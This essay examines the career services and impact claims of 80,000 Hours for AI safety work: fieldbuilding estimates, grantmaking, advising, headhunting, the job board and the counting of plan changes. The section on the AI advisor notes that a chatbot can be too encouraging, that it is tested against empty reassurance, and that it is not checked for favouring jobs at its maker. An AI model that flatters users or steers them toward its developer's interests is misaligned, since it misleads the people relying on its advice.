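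People in other government jobs can do harm too. They might tie AI safety to one political camp, which would make it easier for opponents to dismiss. They might give the impression that somebody is managing the risks when nobody is, or block technology that would have been very beneficial. Mistakes in government are also harder to undo than mistakes in a think tank, because governments are slow to reverse bad policies. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that could have a very bad effect, learn from those with more experience, and take on projects that match their abilities.

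80,000 Hours also warned in 2023 against talking about AI risk in ways that raise tensions between countries. The 2026 review of government work leaves this warning out of its list of harms, although chip controls aimed at China are now central to US policy. People who work on those controls should still take the warning seriously.

### Fieldbuilding and the BlueDot calculation

Government and research both depend on fieldbuilding, which includes running courses and fellowships, managing researchers, organising events and advising people on their careers. In the 80,000 Hours career review *Building the field of AI safety*, Gertler (2026) argues that too few people do this work. Jake McKinnon, who works at 80,000 Hours, told Gertler, "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." Fieldbuilders need no particular credential, but it helps to be adaptable, good with people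 and committed to reducing AI risk.

Gertler reports an estimate by two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes would train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other work. Roughly 87% of the fellows would therefore be preparing for research, though this doesn't establish what the right balance would be. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), an independent headcount, found that nearly as many people worked in policy, governance and advocacy as in technical safety. The categories don't match exactly, because some of the research fellows will have studied governance, but the training still looks much more skewed towards research than the jobs do.

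Gertler's case for fieldbuilding is that an hour of it can lead to many hours of work by other people. His main example is BlueDot Impact, which has run AI safety courses since 2021. It has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter the field, he calculates, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers:

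1,000 people × 10% = 100 careers

BlueDot has seven staff, so this comes to about 14 careers each. Gertler gives no measurement behind the 10%, and the result rises and falls in direct proportion to it:

| Assumed effect of the courses | Extra careers | Extra careers per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 50 | 7 |
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 20% | 200 | 29 |

Even at 0.7%, each member of staff would have added one career, so the argument can survive a much lower figure. (Strictly, if a course makes people 10% more likely to join, it accounts for one in eleven of those who do, or about 91 careers.)

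The other inputs are less reliable than they look. Gertler says just over a thousand people worked full time on AI risk in 2025. If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni work in the field, either BlueDot has taught a very large share of it or the two figures use different definitions of an AI safety job. 80,000 Hours estimates in its own strategy that the field has a few thousand people. If some of BlueDot's course facilitators are not among the seven staff, the calculation also attributes too much of the result to the staff.

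The calculation also leaves out displacement. Suppose 80 of the 100 extra people took jobs that somebody equally good would otherwise have filled. The gain would then be 20 careers, or about three per staff member. That would still be a good result, but a talented person might have as much impact in an unusually influential policy job.

Gertler's other evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% of them named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The survey couldn't include people whom a bad course had put off the field, and a project can be important to someone who would have joined anyway. Coefficient Giving also funds many of these projects. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of its staff argues that past efforts had "large and predictable effects" and lists BlueDot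 among the grantees. 80,000 Hours is a fieldbuilding organisation too, so in this review it is recommending its own kind of work.

Gertler acknowledges that fieldbuilding has drawbacks. The jobs typically pay less than technical ones, impress fewer employers outside AI safety and have no standard entry route. Fieldbuilders can also steer people into the wrong work or put off the most capable people, who have other good options. Some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to how profitable AI could be. Gertler replies that these critics could support only the parts of the field they think are beneficial.

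### Many applicants, few suitable ones

Gertler argues that the field still needs more recruits, even though some of its jobs already draw hundreds of applicants. Gertler says only a small fraction of those applicants have what employers are looking for, and those few tend to receive several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the second best, and some employers can't fill a post at all, especially a senior one. One more excellent candidate could therefore make a big difference.

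The reply is a good argument for finding or training exceptional people, but a much weaker one for recruiting in general. Suppose a job draws 300 applicants and a course adds 30 more with the same range of ability. There is a 30 in 330 chance, or one in eleven, that the best applicant is a newcomer. Ten times out of eleven, the employer hires the same person as before and has more applications to read. A course helps more if it selects unusually able people or teaches a skill that employers can't find.

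It could also prepare people for jobs that few others want. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship. When it advertised for somebody to help run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people. Kairos, which trains students to build AI safety groups at universities, has a similar problem because most of those students have gone on to research.

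These examples show how a newcomer can face constant rejection while employers complain of a shortage. But most of the evidence comes from employers, trainers and funders, who gain from a larger pool of candidates and aren't the ones whose applications fail. Gertler gives no figures for how many suitable people apply to a typical job, or how much better the person hired is than the runner-up. Without those figures, applicants should be careful about treating a general shortage as evidence that they will be hired. They would do better to ask an employer which posts it has failed to fill, and why.

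### Operations, grantmaking, AI security and advocacy

According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, growing organisations have particular trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, recruiting lead and programme manager. The most valuable experience is managing teams or complicated projects, especially at a growing company or charity. A chief of staff might run a hiring round and draft public statements so that the chief executive can deal with more urgent questions.

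Grantmakers decide which projects receive a donor's money. They also look for founders, suggest new projects and advise the people they fund. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published in August 2026, argues that money is growing faster than the number of people able to give it away well. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026.

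Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, said a new AI grantmaker would probably handle more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away an extra $1 billion a year would take between 10 and 33 people. Smaller funders would need more staff to give away the same amount, but grantmaking still has few openings. Even junior jobs are hard to get, because funders want knowledge of AI safety and good judgement about people.

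Muehlhauser also said that without another grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Much of the benefit of a new hire is therefore that grants happen sooner. This can matter a great deal. For example, Coefficient Giving funded two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation, and they would probably have taken other offers if the answer had been slower. The review author discloses that Coefficient Giving is both the main funder of 80,000 Hours and the author's former employer, so its staff's claims need outside support. Its behaviour provides some, because it closed a call for proposals so that staff could look for projects themselves, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, although it would have preferred to do both.

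AI security is mainly an opportunity for people who already work in security. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* explains that they can learn the AI they need much more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. By November 2026, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed two newer programmes, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course for technical people moving into policy. Both came out of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for starting new projects, which Gertler had recommended in April.

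Advocates try to persuade officials, companies or the public to act. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* rates the path "sometimes recommended", lower than the others, because so much depends on personal fit. Yet a survey of AI safety leaders identified advocacy as the part of the field with the fewest resources for its importance. One expert said, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." Good advocates are sociable, can predict how an audience will react, and will settle for partial progress. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later advocates helped the state senator behind it pass a different law, SB 53.

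The public may be easier to persuade than to mobilise. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argued that large majorities already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue was not yet important enough to them. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cited, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named other issues, such as the cost of living. Some of the 56% may have been concerned about data centres rather than AI safety.

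A clumsy advocate can damage the cause, since one bad meeting may make a lawmaker's staff less willing to see other groups. The job market is also small. 80,000 Hours suggests that people without relevant experience first spend about a year in a job such as legislative staffing, lobbying or public relations. It adds that moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than moving the other way.

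## How advising, headhunting and the job board work, and what they achieve

80,000 Hours also tries to get people into the careers it recommends. Its career services team advises people individually, finds candidates for employers and runs a job board. 80,000 Hours says the team had 12 of its 50 staff in early 2026. The website can serve more readers at almost no extra cost, but every advising call takes up an adviser's time, so 80,000 Hours gives priority to the people whose impact it thinks it can increase most.

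### One-on-one advising

Suppose Ines, the payments engineer, can't decide between software jobs on safety teams and technical governance, and applies for a call. The form takes about ten minutes, and she only needs to write a couple of paragraphs on her current thinking, not a finished plan. According to *Talk through what's happening in AI*, 80,000 Hours' advising page as of late November 2026, an automated system helps with the first review. 80,000 Hours based the system's criteria on more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand. If the system is highly confident that staff would agree with its decision, the decision can take effect without anyone reading her application. She can ask for a second review.

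Ines hears back within two to three weeks. If she's accepted, she chooses an adviser, books a video call and gives more information about herself. If not, 80,000 Hours often suggests someone else to talk to or something to read, and she can apply again later.

During the call, the adviser tries to work out what Ines is unusually well placed to do and whether she has a realistic picture of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a May 2026 job advert for advisers, also asks them to judge which introduction or objection is most likely to change what somebody does next. Ines's adviser might tell her which governance jobs are hard to fill and put her in touch with a hiring manager. In 2025 the team made more than 1,500 introductions to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. Advisers sometimes stay in touch afterwards, and 80,000 Hours has made some small grants to help people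 change careers.

80,000 Hours looks for people who want to do a lot of good, think analytically about how, and are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress. By late November 2026 it was also focusing on people who could make a big difference soon, which often meant at least five years of work experience (Ines has six). Two months earlier, the same page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, didn't include this preference. Students can still apply, but the change probably makes it harder for them to get a call. 80,000 Hours assumes that younger people are more willing to change careers and that older people can often contribute sooner, so the new preference puts contributing sooner ahead of willingness to change careers.

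In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its advisers had begun offering calls to talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety, without waiting for them to apply. It also reported raising its standard for accepting applications, which cut the number of calls by about 20%.

The same review gives these figures, from which the third row follows:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
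|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| Average usefulness rating (out of 7) | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.88 | 5.91 | 6.03 |

These ratios only approximate acceptance rates. Some people have more than one call or apply more than once, some never book the call they are offered, and a person who applies in December may not have a call until January. Calls that advisers offer directly may not involve an application. Still, it clearly became much harder to get a call. In 2024 there were about 8,100 more applications than calls, compared with 625 in 2020. When the team was planning to grow, Niel and Michelle wrote in *80,000 Hours one-on-one team plans* that a big worry was more people filling out a form and never getting to speak to anyone.

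The growth in calls is less certain than the table suggests. 80,000 Hours (2021) said it missed its target for calls in 2020, so the starting point was low. 80,000 Hours (2023) later put the one-on-one team's calls in 2022 at three times the 2020 level, but the table's figures imply five times. 80,000 Hours says some of its figures have changed because it now tracks them differently.

80,000 Hours expected to hold about 1,400 calls in 2025. At the end of that year it had four advisers, who planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, or about six a week each. In its May advert, it sought up to three more advisers, who would each take 10 to 12 calls a week. If they manage that, the number of calls could more than double.

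### The AI advisor

People who can't get a call, or don't want to wait, can use an AI advisor without applying. 80,000 Hours released it in late 2025 as a test version called AdvisorBot, which helped people prepare for calls and explore jobs. Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) announced it to a wider audience in September in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable and can search the job board, remember what users tell it and email them about deadlines. Users can choose to add their details to the database that 80,000 Hours searches on behalf of employers.

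The team hasn't retrained the model on 80,000 Hours' articles. Its original training already covered much of the material, and it has instructions to search for articles when details or recent changes matter. This could be a weakness because 80,000 Hours rewrote many of its reviews in 2026, and the model may repeat the old advice if it doesn't search.

A chatbot can also be too encouraging, so the team tests the advisor with imaginary users who rightly suspect that a job is beyond them, and checks that it doesn't offer them empty reassurance. Addison and colleagues don't describe a similar test of whether a model made by Anthropic is even-handed about jobs at Anthropic. Addison has seen the advisor give poorly calibrated answers, and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. In Addison's experience, it will help users find a job in animal welfare if they ask for one,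 but will bring up AI safety if they ask which problem to work on.

The AI advisor's average rating was 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses, almost the same as for human advisors. But users see the rating request only after the AI advisor's fourth message, so the average leaves out anyone who gave up earlier. The two services also have different users, since many people who speak to a human advisor have passed a selection process.

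### Headhunting

80,000 Hours first offered headhunting from 2018 to January 2021. It stopped because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and because it thought it was running too many programmes for its size. It restarted the service in 2023 and called it "sourcing" for a time. By then it knew more potential candidates, and there were more jobs to fill. It also thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which made services with quick results more attractive.

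80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist*, a job advert from summer 2026, describes how a search works. A headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads their comments on a first list, and then uses AI to write a scoring guide for the job. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people. The headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300 and sends the best to the hiring manager, who decides whom to contact. 80,000 Hours has generally left employers to sell the job and assess the candidates.

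Each headhunting search used to take staff two to five hours. In April 2025 80,000 Hours launched an automated version that needed as little as five minutes of their time, and it carried out 100 searches that quarter, more than double its previous record of 47. By the end of the year it had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, so it focused on searches in which a person works with AI. The number of searches still grew because it hired more headhunters. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Hiring managers contacted the suggested candidates more than 2,000 times.

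The number of people who got jobs as a result is harder to determine. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. That ratio is probably too low, because more than half of the searches took place in 2025 and many had little time to lead to a hire. From the start of 2025 to August 2026, the service "helped place" more than 40 people. This is a looser description than the one used for the 24 placements, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the service improved.

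For 15 placements in 2025, 80,000 Hours said the job would probably have stayed empty without the search. Its evidence was that the employer hadn't been considering the person and the person hadn't applied. This is good evidence that the search brought them together, but not that the job would have stayed empty, since the employer might have hired the runner-up instead.

In summer 2026 80,000 Hours also published an estimate of how often its searches find the right person. According to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another job advert, there is a one in six chance that the person an employer eventually hires is among the candidates it sent. About half of the people hired were never in its database, rising to nearly two-thirds for its most important searches. If half are in the database and a sixth make it onto the list, the headhunters pick out about a third of the people they could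 have found:

(1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3

The list would include the eventual hire one time in three if the database were complete and selection were no better than now, and one time in two if selection were perfect and the database stayed the same. So 80,000 Hours may gain more from learning about people already in its database than from adding names. The advertised job includes both tasks, as well as making sure that 80,000 Hours has permission to use people's information and that they would expect it to be used in this way.

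Even the one in six figure doesn't measure the effect of headhunting, because some of those people would have applied anyway.

### The job board

The job board has also grown, from 1,820 vacancies listed in 2020 to 5,498 in 2024, while clicks on them rose from about 147,000 to 962,000. Since 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI in 2025, staff have highlighted jobs related to advanced AI. They still list jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but rely more on outside evaluators to find them and may miss less established employers.

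By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, and another 40 in 2025. These opportunities included volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. The 2025 count was incomplete because the year wasn't over and people often report a new job late or not at all. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times what it has tracked.

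To get a better count of placements, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations, and in March 2026 it reported learning of about 181 new placements that it attributes to the job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. Employers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, but the board was sending them more weak applicants than before.

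The 20.8% figure would be more informative alongside the board's share of all applicants. The board's applicants would be much better than average if it supplied a tenth of the total, but worse than average if it supplied half. The figure also covers only about half of the organisations surveyed, and a top candidate doesn't necessarily get the job.

The satisfaction score doesn't settle the matter either. An employer may be happy with a source that sends one excellent applicant and fifty unsuitable ones, because finding the excellent one is worth reading the extra applications, but the other fifty applicants may be less happy with it.

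### Satisfaction, placements and credit

80,000 Hours' advising page reports that 95% of people would recommend advising to a friend, and that 76% reported changing their plans to something with more impact. Both figures are self-reported by people who had sought out advising or agreed to try it, so they don't establish that it is effective. A new plan may never lead to a new job, and people may have changed their plans for other reasons.

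Suppose Ines's adviser encourages her to consider technical governance, and she rates the call 6 out of 7. A month later she sees a job at an independent auditor on the job board, applies and gets it. 80,000 Hours could now count her three times, as a satisfied advisee, a change of plan and a job board placement. But Ines was already applying to safety teams and knew about technical governance, so she might have found the same job through a friend, in which case 80,000 Hours didn't change where she ended up. If finding it that way would have taken four more months, the gain was four months of her work in the job, minus anything useful she would have done or learned in the meantime.

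A counterfactual placement is a hire that probably wouldn't have happened without the service. As with the BlueDot calculation, the gain is still smaller if somebody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. A simple count of placements also gives a short fellowship the same weight as a senior post.

80,000 Hours' count of placements is too low because some are never reported. The count also includes people who would have found similar work without 80,000 Hours, which makes its effect look too large. Nobody can tell from the published figures which error is bigger.

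Ratings taken soon after a call also can't reveal bad advice that takes years to cause trouble. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes a call before 2019 in which an adviser was too relaxed about the dangers of some biology research. The person published the research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help somebody develop a dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours also told people in 2017 how able they needed to be to do AI safety research, then learned in early 2018 that some experts set a higher standard. 80,000 Hours was too unsure of the new standard to suggest that those people change course.

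### Counting career changes

For most of its history, 80,000 Hours tried to count changed careers directly. By December 2013 it had collected 107 "significant plan changes", according to its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014). In the glossary of its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours defined these as cases where a person told it that they had shifted their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff then scored each change by how much extra impact they expected from it, so a few very promising careers could outweigh hundreds of small changes.

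The best outside check on these counts came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the organisation's largest funder. She contacted some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

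80,000 Hours accepted the criticism and called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It concluded that it had been "overly credulous" about how easily it could change people's careers, especially when they already had ties to effective altruism and might have changed with the movement's help anyway. Five changes it had scored at 100 or more no longer met its standard. It also found that it had ignored some of the skills and contacts people would have gained if they had changed careers later, and that its reasoning about opportunity costs had probably made it look more cost-effective than it was.

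Cotra worked for a funder that had already supported 80,000 Hours, so she wasn't fully independent. But a funder needs to know whether its money is well spent, and her finding was unflattering. Her finding is also the most useful evidence of how far to trust people's first accounts. The correction can't be applied directly to today's figures, because she studied only some of the top cases and 80,000 Hours has since changed its methods and services.

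80,000 Hours then replaced the scores with two new measures. It investigated a small number of "top plan changes" in depth, and counted "criteria-based plan changes" more quickly. A criteria-based change required a person to have taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. The 2020 review recorded 11 net new top changes and 188 criteria-based ones. In it, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had probably caused fewer changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. It guessed that the main reason was that rapid growth up to 2017 had brought in a new audience, including many people who were easy to help.

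The 30% threshold is low. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff counted 266 of them as criteria-based changes and judged 19 of those changes to be the most impressive. If the chance that 80,000 Hours caused the change was exactly 30% in every case, it would have caused only about 80 of the 266. The real number could be well above that, since 30% was the minimum, but any estimate depends on people guessing what they would have done without 80,000 Hours.

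For one user survey, 80,000 Hours drew on people who had already given it feedback and people whose career changes it had already scored. Team leaders also wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. This is a sensible way to find success stories, but it can't show how common they are among everyone who used the services.

More recent reviews have relied mainly on usage figures, ratings and known placements. 80,000 Hours hired someone in 2025 to lead its analysis of its own impact, and in the May 2026 advert it invited new advisers to design studies of "whether advising is working". It sometimes acts on disappointing results. After spending $4.8 million on online adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, it found in 2025 that they weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million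 a year to $1 million.

In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, conducted outside the organisation, 59% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Only personal connections were named more often. The organisation's influence therefore seems to go well beyond the people it advises.

However, the survey covers only people who are involved in effective altruism and chose to answer. It leaves out those who read the advice and lost interest, and probably misses many who work on AI safety without joining the movement. 80,000 Hours now wants to reach a much wider audience, so the survey will become less informative about the people the organisation is trying to help. The answers also do not separate advising from the website, the podcast or the job board.

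None of these figures has a comparison group. 80,000 Hours could create one fairly easily, because it already turns away thousands of applicants. It could take 200 people on the borderline of acceptance, offer calls to 100 of them at random, and ask all 200 about their work two years later. If 30 of those offered a call and 24 of the others were working on AI risk, the best estimate would be that the offers had led to six extra careers, even if all 30 people credited their adviser. With groups this small, a gap of six could easily be luck, so 80,000 Hours would need to repeat the test over several years. The result wouldn't depend on anyone's guess about what they would otherwise have done, but it would apply to borderline applicants and might understate what a call does for the strongest ones.
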